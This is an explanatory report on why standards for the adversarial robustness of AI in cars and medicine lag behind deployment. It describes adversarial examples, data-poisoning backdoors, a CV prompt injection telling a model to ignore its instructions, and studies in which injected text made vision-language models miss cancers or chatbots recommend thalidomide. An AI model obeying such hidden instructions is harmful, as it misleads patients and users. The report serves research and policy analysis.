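# Standards for the adversarial robustness of safety-critical AI: why they lag behind deployment and what that means for users

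## What is adversarial robustness, and what does a standard add?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working correctly when someone deliberately chooses inputs or data to make it fail. It matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. These now include AI systems that steer cars, trigger emergency brakes and read medical images. Makers of safety-critical products usually work to standards. A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A maker of brake fluid or electrical insulation can look up which test to run and which result is good enough, but no agreed standard sets a test and a passing result for most AI systems' resistance to deliberate attack.

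The best-known attack uses an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Adversarial examples drew wide attention later, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied them in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition. They searched for the change to a picture that would most increase a network's error, and found that a "hardly perceptible" change could make the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so an attacker may be able to prepare an attack on a substitute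 without access to the target model.

### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a simple linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products to get a score. A positive score means one class (say, "stop sign") and a negative score means another.

Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. Suppose that the attacker may change each number by at most ε, the perturbation budget. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value whose weight is positive and raises every value whose weight is negative. All the small effects then point the same way, and their sum is

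shift in score = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 2/255, the shift is 2/255 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.18.

Image files commonly store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker has changed each one by two steps, which nobody would notice. The attack lowers the model's score from 1.0 to −0.18. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of "stop sign" falls from 73% to 46%, and the model gives the wrong answer. The shift is this large mainly because the image has so many inputs. On a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with the same weights and budget, the score would shift by about 0.006.

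Random noise of the same strength does very little, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If all 150,528 weights have size 0.001 and the direction of each change is random, the score typically moves by about 0.003, almost 400 times less than under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the practical effect in experiments on handwritten digits, where they allowed much larger changes of up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise left the figure at 86 to 90%, depending on the type of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

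Because a deep network has no single list of weights to read off, the same researchers computed how its error would respond to a tiny change in each input value, then moved every value by ε in the direction that would increase the error. This quick calculation caused errors in a wide variety of models, which they took as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models.

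Later evidence weakens that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly between a normal input and its adversarial version. The two inputs lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above illustrates how small changes can add up, but it fully accounts only for linear models. Theorists are still working out why deep networks are so vulnerable. One recent paper on the type of network most common in image recognition states its conclusion in its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

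### Attacks, faults, bad weather and hacking

An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model. The change can be physical and visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Some methods require no inside knowledge of the model. The attacker sends it queries and observes its answers, and recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

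Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data to degrade the model in general or to plant a specific error. In the first backdoor attack of this type, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model misclassified any image that carried the patch. Such a model can still perform normally on images without the patch, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. A maker who buys a pre-trained model or collects training data from the internet can end up with a poisoned model without knowing it.

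Prompt injection affects systems built on large language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may comply, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between the operator's instructions and the material to be processed. David C doubts that anyone will ever remove this weakness completely.

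Unlike ordinary faults, all three involve a person who wants the system to fail. If a model misses a tumour because its training data contained few like it, the model is inaccurate but has not been attacked. Vassilev and colleagues do not cover such flaws.

The word "robustness" also covers the effects of rain, fog and a dirty lens, which are different from attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a widely used test for such effects, which applies 75 corruptions from the categories of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to a standard set of photographs. A good result on this test is little evidence of resistance to attack, because an attacker searches for the one pattern that would fool the camera, which rain would produce only by chance. The gap between 0.003 and 1.18 in the worked example gives an idea of how much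 difference that search makes. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), uses "robustness" more narrowly, for standards that deal with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the environment, and places evasion and poisoning under "cybersecurity".

In conventional hacking, an intruder might steal a password or exploit a programming error to run their own code. The maker can usually correct the error with a patch. In an evasion attack, the software runs exactly as its programmers wrote it, and the input arrives through a normal channel such as the camera. The weakness is in the learned weights, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. A car or a scanner can face both problems, and securing its network connection does not protect it against a manipulated picture.

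### From law down to guidance

Several kinds of document deal with product safety, and some are much more binding than others. The basic division, between voluntary standards and mandatory technical regulations, comes from world trade law, according to course material from the Jean Monnet Program, an academic law programme. The US International Trade Administration also describes standards as voluntary. The table lists the documents from most to least binding.

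| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Binding |
| Regulation | Usually a ministry or agency acting under a law | Binding |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Voluntary, with a legal benefit for those who follow it |
| International standard | Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Voluntary |
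| Technical specification | The same bodies, while a subject is still developing or full agreement is out of reach | Voluntary and often provisional |
| Technical report | The same bodies | Information only |
| Guidance | Regulators, agencies, standards bodies | Advice |

In the EU, "Regulation" is also the name for a law that applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is one.

The legal benefit of a harmonised standard is the presumption of conformity. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, authorities presume that products following it meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The JRC points out that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot have this effect.

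Technical reports have a similar limit. ISO publishes them to inform, often with survey data or an account of the state of the art, and its *Conformity assessment for standards writers* (2016) advises against using them as stand-alone requirements when assessing a product. A technical report on neural networks may be excellent, but no product can fail it. The same is true of the NIST reference work, whose preface describes it as voluntary and without the force of law. When a maker or a ministry announces "a standard" for AI robustness, readers may want to check which row of the table the document belongs in.

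### What a usable robustness standard needs

Even with a robustness standard, a buyer or regulator may be unable to tell a robust system from a weak one. To make that possible, the standard needs a threat model, a test method, a pass mark and someone to check that systems meet it.

The threat model is what the testers assume an attacker knows, wants and can change. In a "white-box" test, the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a "black-box" test the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The meaning of a good result depends on these assumptions. In a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using sophisticated mathematics. A standard that assumed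 attackers could change each value by only two steps of brightness would not have tested for these changes.

A test method has to be precise enough for two laboratories to get the same result. ISO expects it to cover the choice and preparation of samples, the equipment, the data to record and the acceptable measurement uncertainty. For an AI system, this would include which attacks the tester runs, on which images, and how many attempts each attack gets. For some models, a mathematical guarantee known as certified robustness can replace the attacks.

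ISO's guidance also calls for limits of acceptance and rejection, in other words a pass mark. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large improvement, but whether 17.9% would be tolerable in an emergency brake is a decision about risk that can't be settled by testing. NIST declines to recommend an acceptable level because it depends on the application. The JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every AI system, and expects them to specify how makers should choose and justify their own. The maker would then in effect set the pass mark, so a good deal depends on who reviews the choice.

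The checker can be the maker (a "first party"), the buyer (a "second party") or an independent body (a "third party"). ISO's product standards must be neutral, so that any of these parties could apply them, and must not specify who carries out the test. ISO also runs no certification schemes. A law, a contract or a separate scheme has to specify the checker, so no ISO product standard can supply all four elements by itself.

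A complete set for the picture model above might look like this (the figures are invented). The attacker knows the whole model and may change each value by up to 2/255. The tester runs a named attack on 10,000 images not used in training. The model passes if the attack overturns no more than 1% of its correct answers. An independent laboratory runs the test and signs the result. The weather-and-blur benchmark has a clear test method but lacks the other three elements. It was designed for research, so it didn't need them.

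### Dating the gap

The standards gap is the period when a system is in general use but no agreed adversarial test or pass mark applies to it. Measuring the gap requires three dates: when the system entered general use, when someone first demonstrated an attack on that kind of system, and when a requirement took effect.

The gap runs from the first date to the third, and it is still open if the third has not arrived. The date of the first attack affects how one judges the delay, because until then makers and authorities could say, with some justification, that they did not know. If researchers showed the attack before the product reached the market, nobody has that excuse for any part of the gap. A laboratory demonstration counts as an attack here, although it proves only that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out against the public.

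The third date is when a requirement takes effect, which can be long after publication. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the text as adopted gave high-risk systems a transition period of two or three years. A general duty to manage cybersecurity does not close the gap either if no adversarial test or pass mark supports it.

SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, is a precedent for long delays in fixing a known weakness. According to David C, people first described the technique in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases and few operators had protected them. Break-ins and data leaks continued for another decade before better default settings made the problem rare. David C sees a risk that prompt injection will follow the same course. Programmers could fully prevent SQL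 injection by making the database treat user input strictly as data, but no equivalent fix is available for language models.

The law still applies where no robustness standard exists. A court can hold a maker liable for a defective car, and a regulator can order a recall. Article 15 of the AI Act contains a general robustness requirement. Criminal law also covers at least some attackers. Most participants in a July 2022 workshop held by Stanford and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI, but they wanted US agencies to clarify how AI security fits into the rules they already enforce. Without a standard, a court or an agency has to decide case by case how much robustness would have been enough, often after somebody has been harmed, and makers have no agreed figure to aim for beforehand.

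## Can driving systems on the road be fooled, and what do the rules require?

Researchers have fooled the driving systems of several commercial cars, but published attacks work much less reliably on real cars than early demonstrations suggested. The newest international rules, which a UN body adopted in June 2026, rely more on the manufacturer's argument that a vehicle is safe than on fixed tests.

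### Attacks on commercial cars

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported in 2019 that a few small stickers on the road could make a Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the lane for oncoming traffic, because the software mistook them for a lane marking. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee altered one digit of a 35 mph speed limit sign with a strip of tape. The camera in an older Tesla read the limit as 85, and the car began to accelerate. A newer version of the camera did not make the same mistake.

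Both teams reported attacks they already knew worked on one make of car, so their results don't show how often such attacks succeed in general. Ningfei Wang and colleagues measured this more systematically in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the academic security conference NDSS in 2025. Most earlier studies had attacked sign-reading models built for research, but Wang's team tried published attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations with three runs each. Two combinations worked, both in all three runs, and both involved the STOP sign and the same car model.

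Three runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about once in 20 series, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. A single failed combination is therefore weak evidence that a car can withstand that attack. The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern, in which attacks that had done well against research models mostly failed on cars.

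Wang and colleagues think a large part of the reason is a design common in commercial systems, which they call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has driven past, even if the camera no longer detects it.

If a car remembers the signs it has read, an attacker who wants to hide a STOP sign has to fool the camera during the whole approach, because one correct reading is enough. Suppose the camera has 60 chances to read the sign, and the attack has a 95% chance of defeating each one, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But the car's memory helps an attacker who wants it to see a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign deceives the camera in only 5% of the pictures, the chance of at least one false reading is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. These numbers are invented, and real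 results would be less extreme because successive pictures look alike. Still, an attack's success rate on single pictures can greatly overstate or understate its chance of fooling the car. A useful test would have to include the car's memory, and preferably the complete vehicle.

Two things limit how reassuring the study is. It used attacks that other researchers had already published, and attack methods have developed since. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses text-to-image generators to design patterns that a car mistakes for a real sign but people find unremarkable. A maker can also change a car's recognition software with an update, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

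All these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Public figures don't show whether anyone has ever deliberately caused a crash this way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and another 787 involving systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) does not break these totals down by cause. An altered sign also leaves little trace, because the car's software registers no fault and the attacker can remove the sticker afterwards. To identify such an attack, investigators would need the car's camera images and a reason to check them.

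### The new UN rules on automated driving

The main international rules for vehicles come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is its counterpart under a separate agreement, whose members include countries, such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Makers in a country must follow a global technical regulation only after that country puts it into law. China's representative said in January 2026 that China was basing its national rules on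 the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

Regulation 185, which was voted on in June, cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

Under the new rules, a maker has four main tasks, according to a summary of GTR 26 in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN work on vehicle rules.

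- The maker runs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which a company finds and controls risks. According to UN News (2026), auditors examine this system.
- It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a test track and on real roads.
- It writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.
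- It monitors vehicles after sale and reports safety problems to the authorities.

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU had already moved partly in this direction with its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. These kept performance requirements and tests but added a safety management system and documents from the manufacturer, on the grounds that automated driving is too complex for tests alone.

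This approach has security advantages over a fixed test. A maker can train its system to pass a fixed test, and an attacker can choose something the test leaves out. A safety case can cover whatever the maker and the authority think of, and the maker can revise it when researchers publish a new attack. But two makers can win approval with very different evidence, and if neither the maker nor the authority thinks of altered signs, no standard test will reveal the omission.

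The closest thing to a pass mark is in the guidance for the new rules, which describes the required safety level as at least that of "a competent and careful human driver", according to a drafting paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. This standard could in principle work well for adversarial examples. A careful driver would still stop at a STOP sign with a few stickers on it, so an authority could reasonably conclude that a car that drives on does not meet the standard.

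But the comparison is hard to apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft GTR did not define the human baseline or explain how a maker should show that its system meets it. It asked NHTSA to develop measurable criteria for specific driving scenarios instead. The objection is stronger for attacks than for ordinary driving. Crash statistics give a rough idea of how well people drive in traffic, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well people cope with signs designed to deceive a machine.

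Regulation 185 clearly provides one of the four elements of a usable robustness standard, which is someone to check. The approval authority and its technical services do this. The regulation outlines a test method (simulation, track and road) but leaves much of the detail to the maker. The pass mark is a comparison with human driving. How well the regulation covers deliberate attacks depends heavily on which attackers the maker considers in its safety case.

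The provisions for checking compliance with Regulation 185 are also unfinished. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the rules and decide what evidence to accept. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). By then the regulation may have been in force for over a month.

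A new working group is to start amending both texts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its final proposals are due by January 2029. It will consider end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. Japan has warned that such a model's decisions are hard to understand, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. All three problems would also make an attack harder to detect. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of a framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

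The new rules also do not cover many of the cars people drive today. Regulation 185 applies to automated driving systems, but the attacks on Teslas and the tests by Wang and colleagues involved cars whose drivers remain responsible. Other UN regulations cover driver assistance and emergency braking.

The rules on emergency brakes show that WP.29 can write detailed tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2026 WP.29's experts discussed how to test whether a car brakes for a pedestrian at night, down to the lighting levels and the design of the dummy. They want the amendment to take effect in September 2028, with transition periods until 2030 or 2031. A night-time test measures how well the system works in the dark, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, for the same reason that the weather-and-blur benchmark doesn't.

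### Cybersecurity and AI safety standards for cars

*UN Regulation No. 155* (consolidated text, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), on vehicle cybersecurity, already requires makers to deal with attackers. A maker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to identify threats, protect its vehicles and respond to attacks. An authority then has to approve each vehicle type, for which the maker must assess the risks, take protective measures and run enough suitable tests to show that the measures work. An annex lists threats to consider, such as false messages sent to the vehicle and the misuse of software updates.

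Regulation 155 thus comes closer to a threat model than Regulation 185 does, and it also has authorities assess makers. But it sets no adversarial test or pass mark for the models that interpret camera images, and authorities work out their own methods and criteria. According to guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority must share information about its assessment with the other authorities before it grants its first approval, and they then have 14 days to comment. This may make practice more uniform over time, but it does not give makers an agreed figure to aim for.

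It is also unclear whether the regulation covers altered road signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A sticker on a sign deceives the camera, which is an electronic component, but the attacker has not touched the vehicle, sent it a message or broken into its software, so a maker could read the definition either way.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives makers a method for the same work: identify what an attacker might target, rate how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, and decide how to treat the risk. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely onto the standard. A maker could use this method to write a good threat model for altered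 signs, which ought to rate as an easy attack because they are cheap to produce and need no access to the car. The method does not specify how many altered signs to test or how many errors to accept. Because the standard is voluntary, it also has no body of its own to check that makers follow it, though in practice an authority applying Regulation 155 can do so.

AI safety is covered by a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full international standard. It applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO's published scope statement covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It does not list deliberate attack as a cause, although a maker could treat a sign misread because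 of a malicious sticker as an inadequate output.

The specification also describes properties that a maker can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim", according to BSI's *Road vehicles*, a page from the UK's national standards body. This again makes the maker responsible for much of the threat model, the evidence and the performance target. Like ISO's standards, the specification does not name anyone to check the maker's work.

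A manufacturer's cybersecurity and safety engineers may therefore each leave the problem of altered signs to the other team. The cybersecurity engineers may see an altered sign as a weakness of the AI model, because nobody has broken into anything, while the safety engineers may see it as sabotage and so a matter for cybersecurity. The rules allow the manufacturer to give the job to either team, but an authority would have to ask whether it has done so.

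The same uncertainty could affect the monitoring of vehicles after sale. One proposal for the guidance on Regulation 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, changes the description of the cybersecurity incidents that makers should report. The description would widen from a compromised control unit (one of the small computers in the vehicle) to any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, but it would no longer mention manipulation of the automated driving system's control channel. A maker might report a sticker attack as a threat to the unit that processes camera images, or it might decide that the unit worked normally and report nothing. If it reported nothing, the authorities would not learn of the attack through this reporting system.

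### The UN working group on AI in vehicles

In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany asked WP.29 to set up a working group on assessing AI. Makers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities and their technical services had no "frame of reference" for auditing how makers developed them, according to the proposal on GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). WP.29 agreed to create the group, which is to review existing standards and research and write a reference document on good practice.

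The group's first drafts listed risks at each stage of an AI system's life. The secretariat's April 2026 catalogue had 23 risks, including data poisoning, while a text from the car industry had 14. The May 2026 draft, a WP.29 document about AI, included evasion attacks as entry 6.1, "adversarial input manipulation", among the risks that arise while a system is in use.

Participants disagreed about how far the document should go. The table gives the main positions as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, including in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OICA is the international association of vehicle makers, CLEPA represents suppliers, and AAPC represents American carmakers.

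| Participant | Date (2026) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April | Add six organisational risks, including too little independence between those who develop a system and those who verify it |
| Germany and Japan | May | Add recommended requirements, including test criteria and thresholds |
| France | June | Keep adversarial input manipulation and unreliable estimates of uncertainty in the list of risks |
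| OICA and CLEPA | June | Merge, move or delete several entries, and restructure the table of risk management practices |
| AAPC | June | Use neutral language and do not pre-empt future regulation |
| United States | June | Some parts of the draft fall outside the group's mandate |
| Netherlands | October | Regulate AI through a management system, without AI tests for each product |

France asked to keep entry 6.1, which suggests that removing it was under discussion. France also opposed an industry proposal on how to explain measures against a lack of robustness. The industry's requests in June concerned other entries, such as the one on concept drift, in which conditions gradually move away from those the model was trained on.

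For adversarial robustness, the proposal from Germany and Japan matters more than whether entry 6.1 is kept. An authority can use a list of risks to decide what to ask about, and with test criteria and thresholds it could also judge the answers. The Dutch proposal would instead use an AI management system covering data, development, verification and changes to the model, and makers would not need a new approval for each update. That would suit models that change often, but an authority could approve a company's procedures without ever seeing how the finished car performs under attack.

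So far the group has moved towards general description. At its June meeting, it limited the draft's examples to driving functions and asked for another year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A July proposal was to move the risk-by-risk table of practices to an annex and discuss common themes in the main text. The August 2026 version, which the group discussed in September, has such an annex and draws its practices from ISO/PAS 8800, Regulation 155 and other existing documents, GlobalAutoRegs reports. According to the same source, later instructions tell the drafters to avoid "prescriptive guidance". They also let participants request changes to the risks.

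WP.29 expects the finished document in June 2027, more than two years after the United Kingdom and Germany described the problem. It will be a reference document, so it will not bind manufacturers, and at most it will supply part of a threat model. In March 2026 Sweden's representative supported the group's revised mandate but said WP.29 still has to clarify in the longer term how approval authorities should assess AI.

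### Self-certification and new standards in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the legally binding Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves the vehicles beforehand. NHTSA writes the standards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

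No US federal standard yet sets performance requirements for automated driving. In March 2026, NHTSA announced the start of work on one. US law requires such a standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and state its requirements in objective terms. Test procedures must also be objective, so that a manufacturer can ensure its vehicle complies.

This is a much stricter condition than the one behind Regulation 185. "As safe as a careful driver" would probably not satisfy it without a measurable definition. An NHTSA requirement on adversarial robustness would need a set test and a clear result, which are the weakest elements of the UN rules. The manufacturer would check its own compliance first, and NHTSA could step in later. The need for objectivity may also discourage the agency from including attacks, since it would have to choose particular attacks and a tolerable error rate and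 defend both choices.

A finished standard is probably years away. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project with an industry consortium to gather data for the first performance standards (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The agency has also dropped AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles that could have served in the interim, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Its other recent proposals mostly adapt old rules to vehicles without a driver, for example by exempting them from windscreen wiper requirements.

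NHTSA is also updating its voluntary 2017 guidance for developers and will release the new version chapter by chapter, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The agency has named 15 possible chapters, on subjects such as safety cases, testing methods, road works and how a vehicle behaves after a crash. None of the titles mentions cybersecurity or deliberate attacks, although the 2017 guidance had a section on vehicle cybersecurity. The chapters on safety cases or testing could still cover attacks. The public can comment until at least July 2027.

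NHTSA can ask for evidence sooner by attaching conditions to the exemptions that companies need to deploy vehicles that don't meet all the existing standards. In July 2026, it announced that the robotaxi company Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under a conditional exemption. The conditions can change as the technology develops, so NHTSA could require an exempted company to report how its vehicles respond to altered signs and road markings. This would produce test results for one fleet well before a general standard exists, but not for the much larger number of ordinary cars that meet the existing standards and need no exemption.

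## Can medical AI be fooled, and what do regulators ask of it?

Researchers have made medical AI models miss tumours, misread heart traces and recommend dangerous drugs. The best-known experiments used research models and general-purpose AI models, not devices that a regulator had authorised. US law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to protect them against cyberattacks, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started to ask about attacks on AI in particular. But neither the United States nor the EU sets an adversarial test or a pass mark for medical AI, and device rules do not cover many of the chatbots that people consult about their health.

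### Altered scans and heart traces

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) attacked models from three areas of medicine and were highly successful, both with and without full knowledge of the models. They also argued that medicine may be unusually vulnerable because so much money depends on diagnoses. Finlayson returned to the subject with other colleagues in the journal *Science* in 2019.

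Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide from a photograph whether a mole justifies surgery. A clinic that profits from the operation could alter the photograph until the model approves it, and could repeat the fraud many times. Because the clinic takes the photograph itself, it wouldn't need to break into a computer, and encrypting the photograph on its way to the insurer wouldn't prevent the fraud. An unnecessary operation that goes well also gives nobody an obvious reason to investigate, whereas a crash might be investigated if a car drove through a STOP sign.

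Attacks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity, need a different technique because the usual methods leave small square steps that no heart produces. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to smooth the changes. The researchers used data from a 2017 competition to sort short ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. *Nature Medicine* published their work in 2020.

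Another paper, *ECGadv* (2019), tested whether doctors would notice such changes. Three cardiologists labelled 12 original traces and 36 altered versions in random order, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They judged the rhythm by the intervals between the peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. They thought the slight irregularities might be instrument noise.

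So a cardiologist who reads the trace may not detect the attack but will probably still reach the right diagnosis. The attack is most dangerous when the model's output determines which traces a doctor sees first, or whether a doctor sees them at all.

### Hidden instructions for general-purpose models

More recent experiments use prompt injection, often against vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four general-purpose models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the text, in the image itself or in the image before it.

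| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All 594 attacks used images from the same 18 patients, so the exact percentages could be quite different for other patients. The experiment could not measure false alarms because every image showed a cancer. Even without an attack, the models missed too many cancers to be reliable diagnostic tools, but all four missed many more under attack.

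Some of the instructions were hard for a person to see because the text was tiny or almost the same colour as the background. Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% of cancers when the text was clear and 33% when it was faint. Clusmann and colleagues also tried three defences: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the answer, and combining the two. The ethical instruction reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but none of the defences worked on the other three models.

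Chatbots that give medical advice have a similar weakness. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small, inexpensive models in 12 medical situations. In half of the conversations, the researchers secretly added instructions to the patient's messages. The models gave the unsafe or unsuitable recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted after the patient asked about safety.

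Some of this advice was more dangerous than the rest. In 45 of the attacks, the researchers tried to promote red ginseng. But in a follow-up in October 2025, they tried to make three leading models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. They succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without an attack, none of the models recommended the drug.

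The follow-up assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser could change messages before they reached the model. An attacker with that much control could also rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen, even if the model were perfectly robust. The model's weakness matters more when an attacker can only influence something the model reads, such as a web page or a referral letter. A standard for medical chatbots would need to specify which of these attackers it covers, because each requires different defences.

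In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 video clips from surgery and endoscopy. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and surgical sponges. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
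| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

The attacks could make a model miss a real problem or report one that wasn't there. When no bleeding was visible, Qwen 2.5-VL answered correctly 70% of the time, but only 3% of the time when a caption falsely reported bleeding. A surgeon might notice such a caption, so Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as ordinary information from the equipment. In clips with real bleeding, the disguised text was as effective as the obvious caption against o4-mini-high but much less effective against both Gemini models.

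Asking a model to reason step by step was not a reliable defence. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy on bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant than its predecessor, and its answers occasionally included a warning about inconsistent text in the video. The models in all three studies came out before November 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

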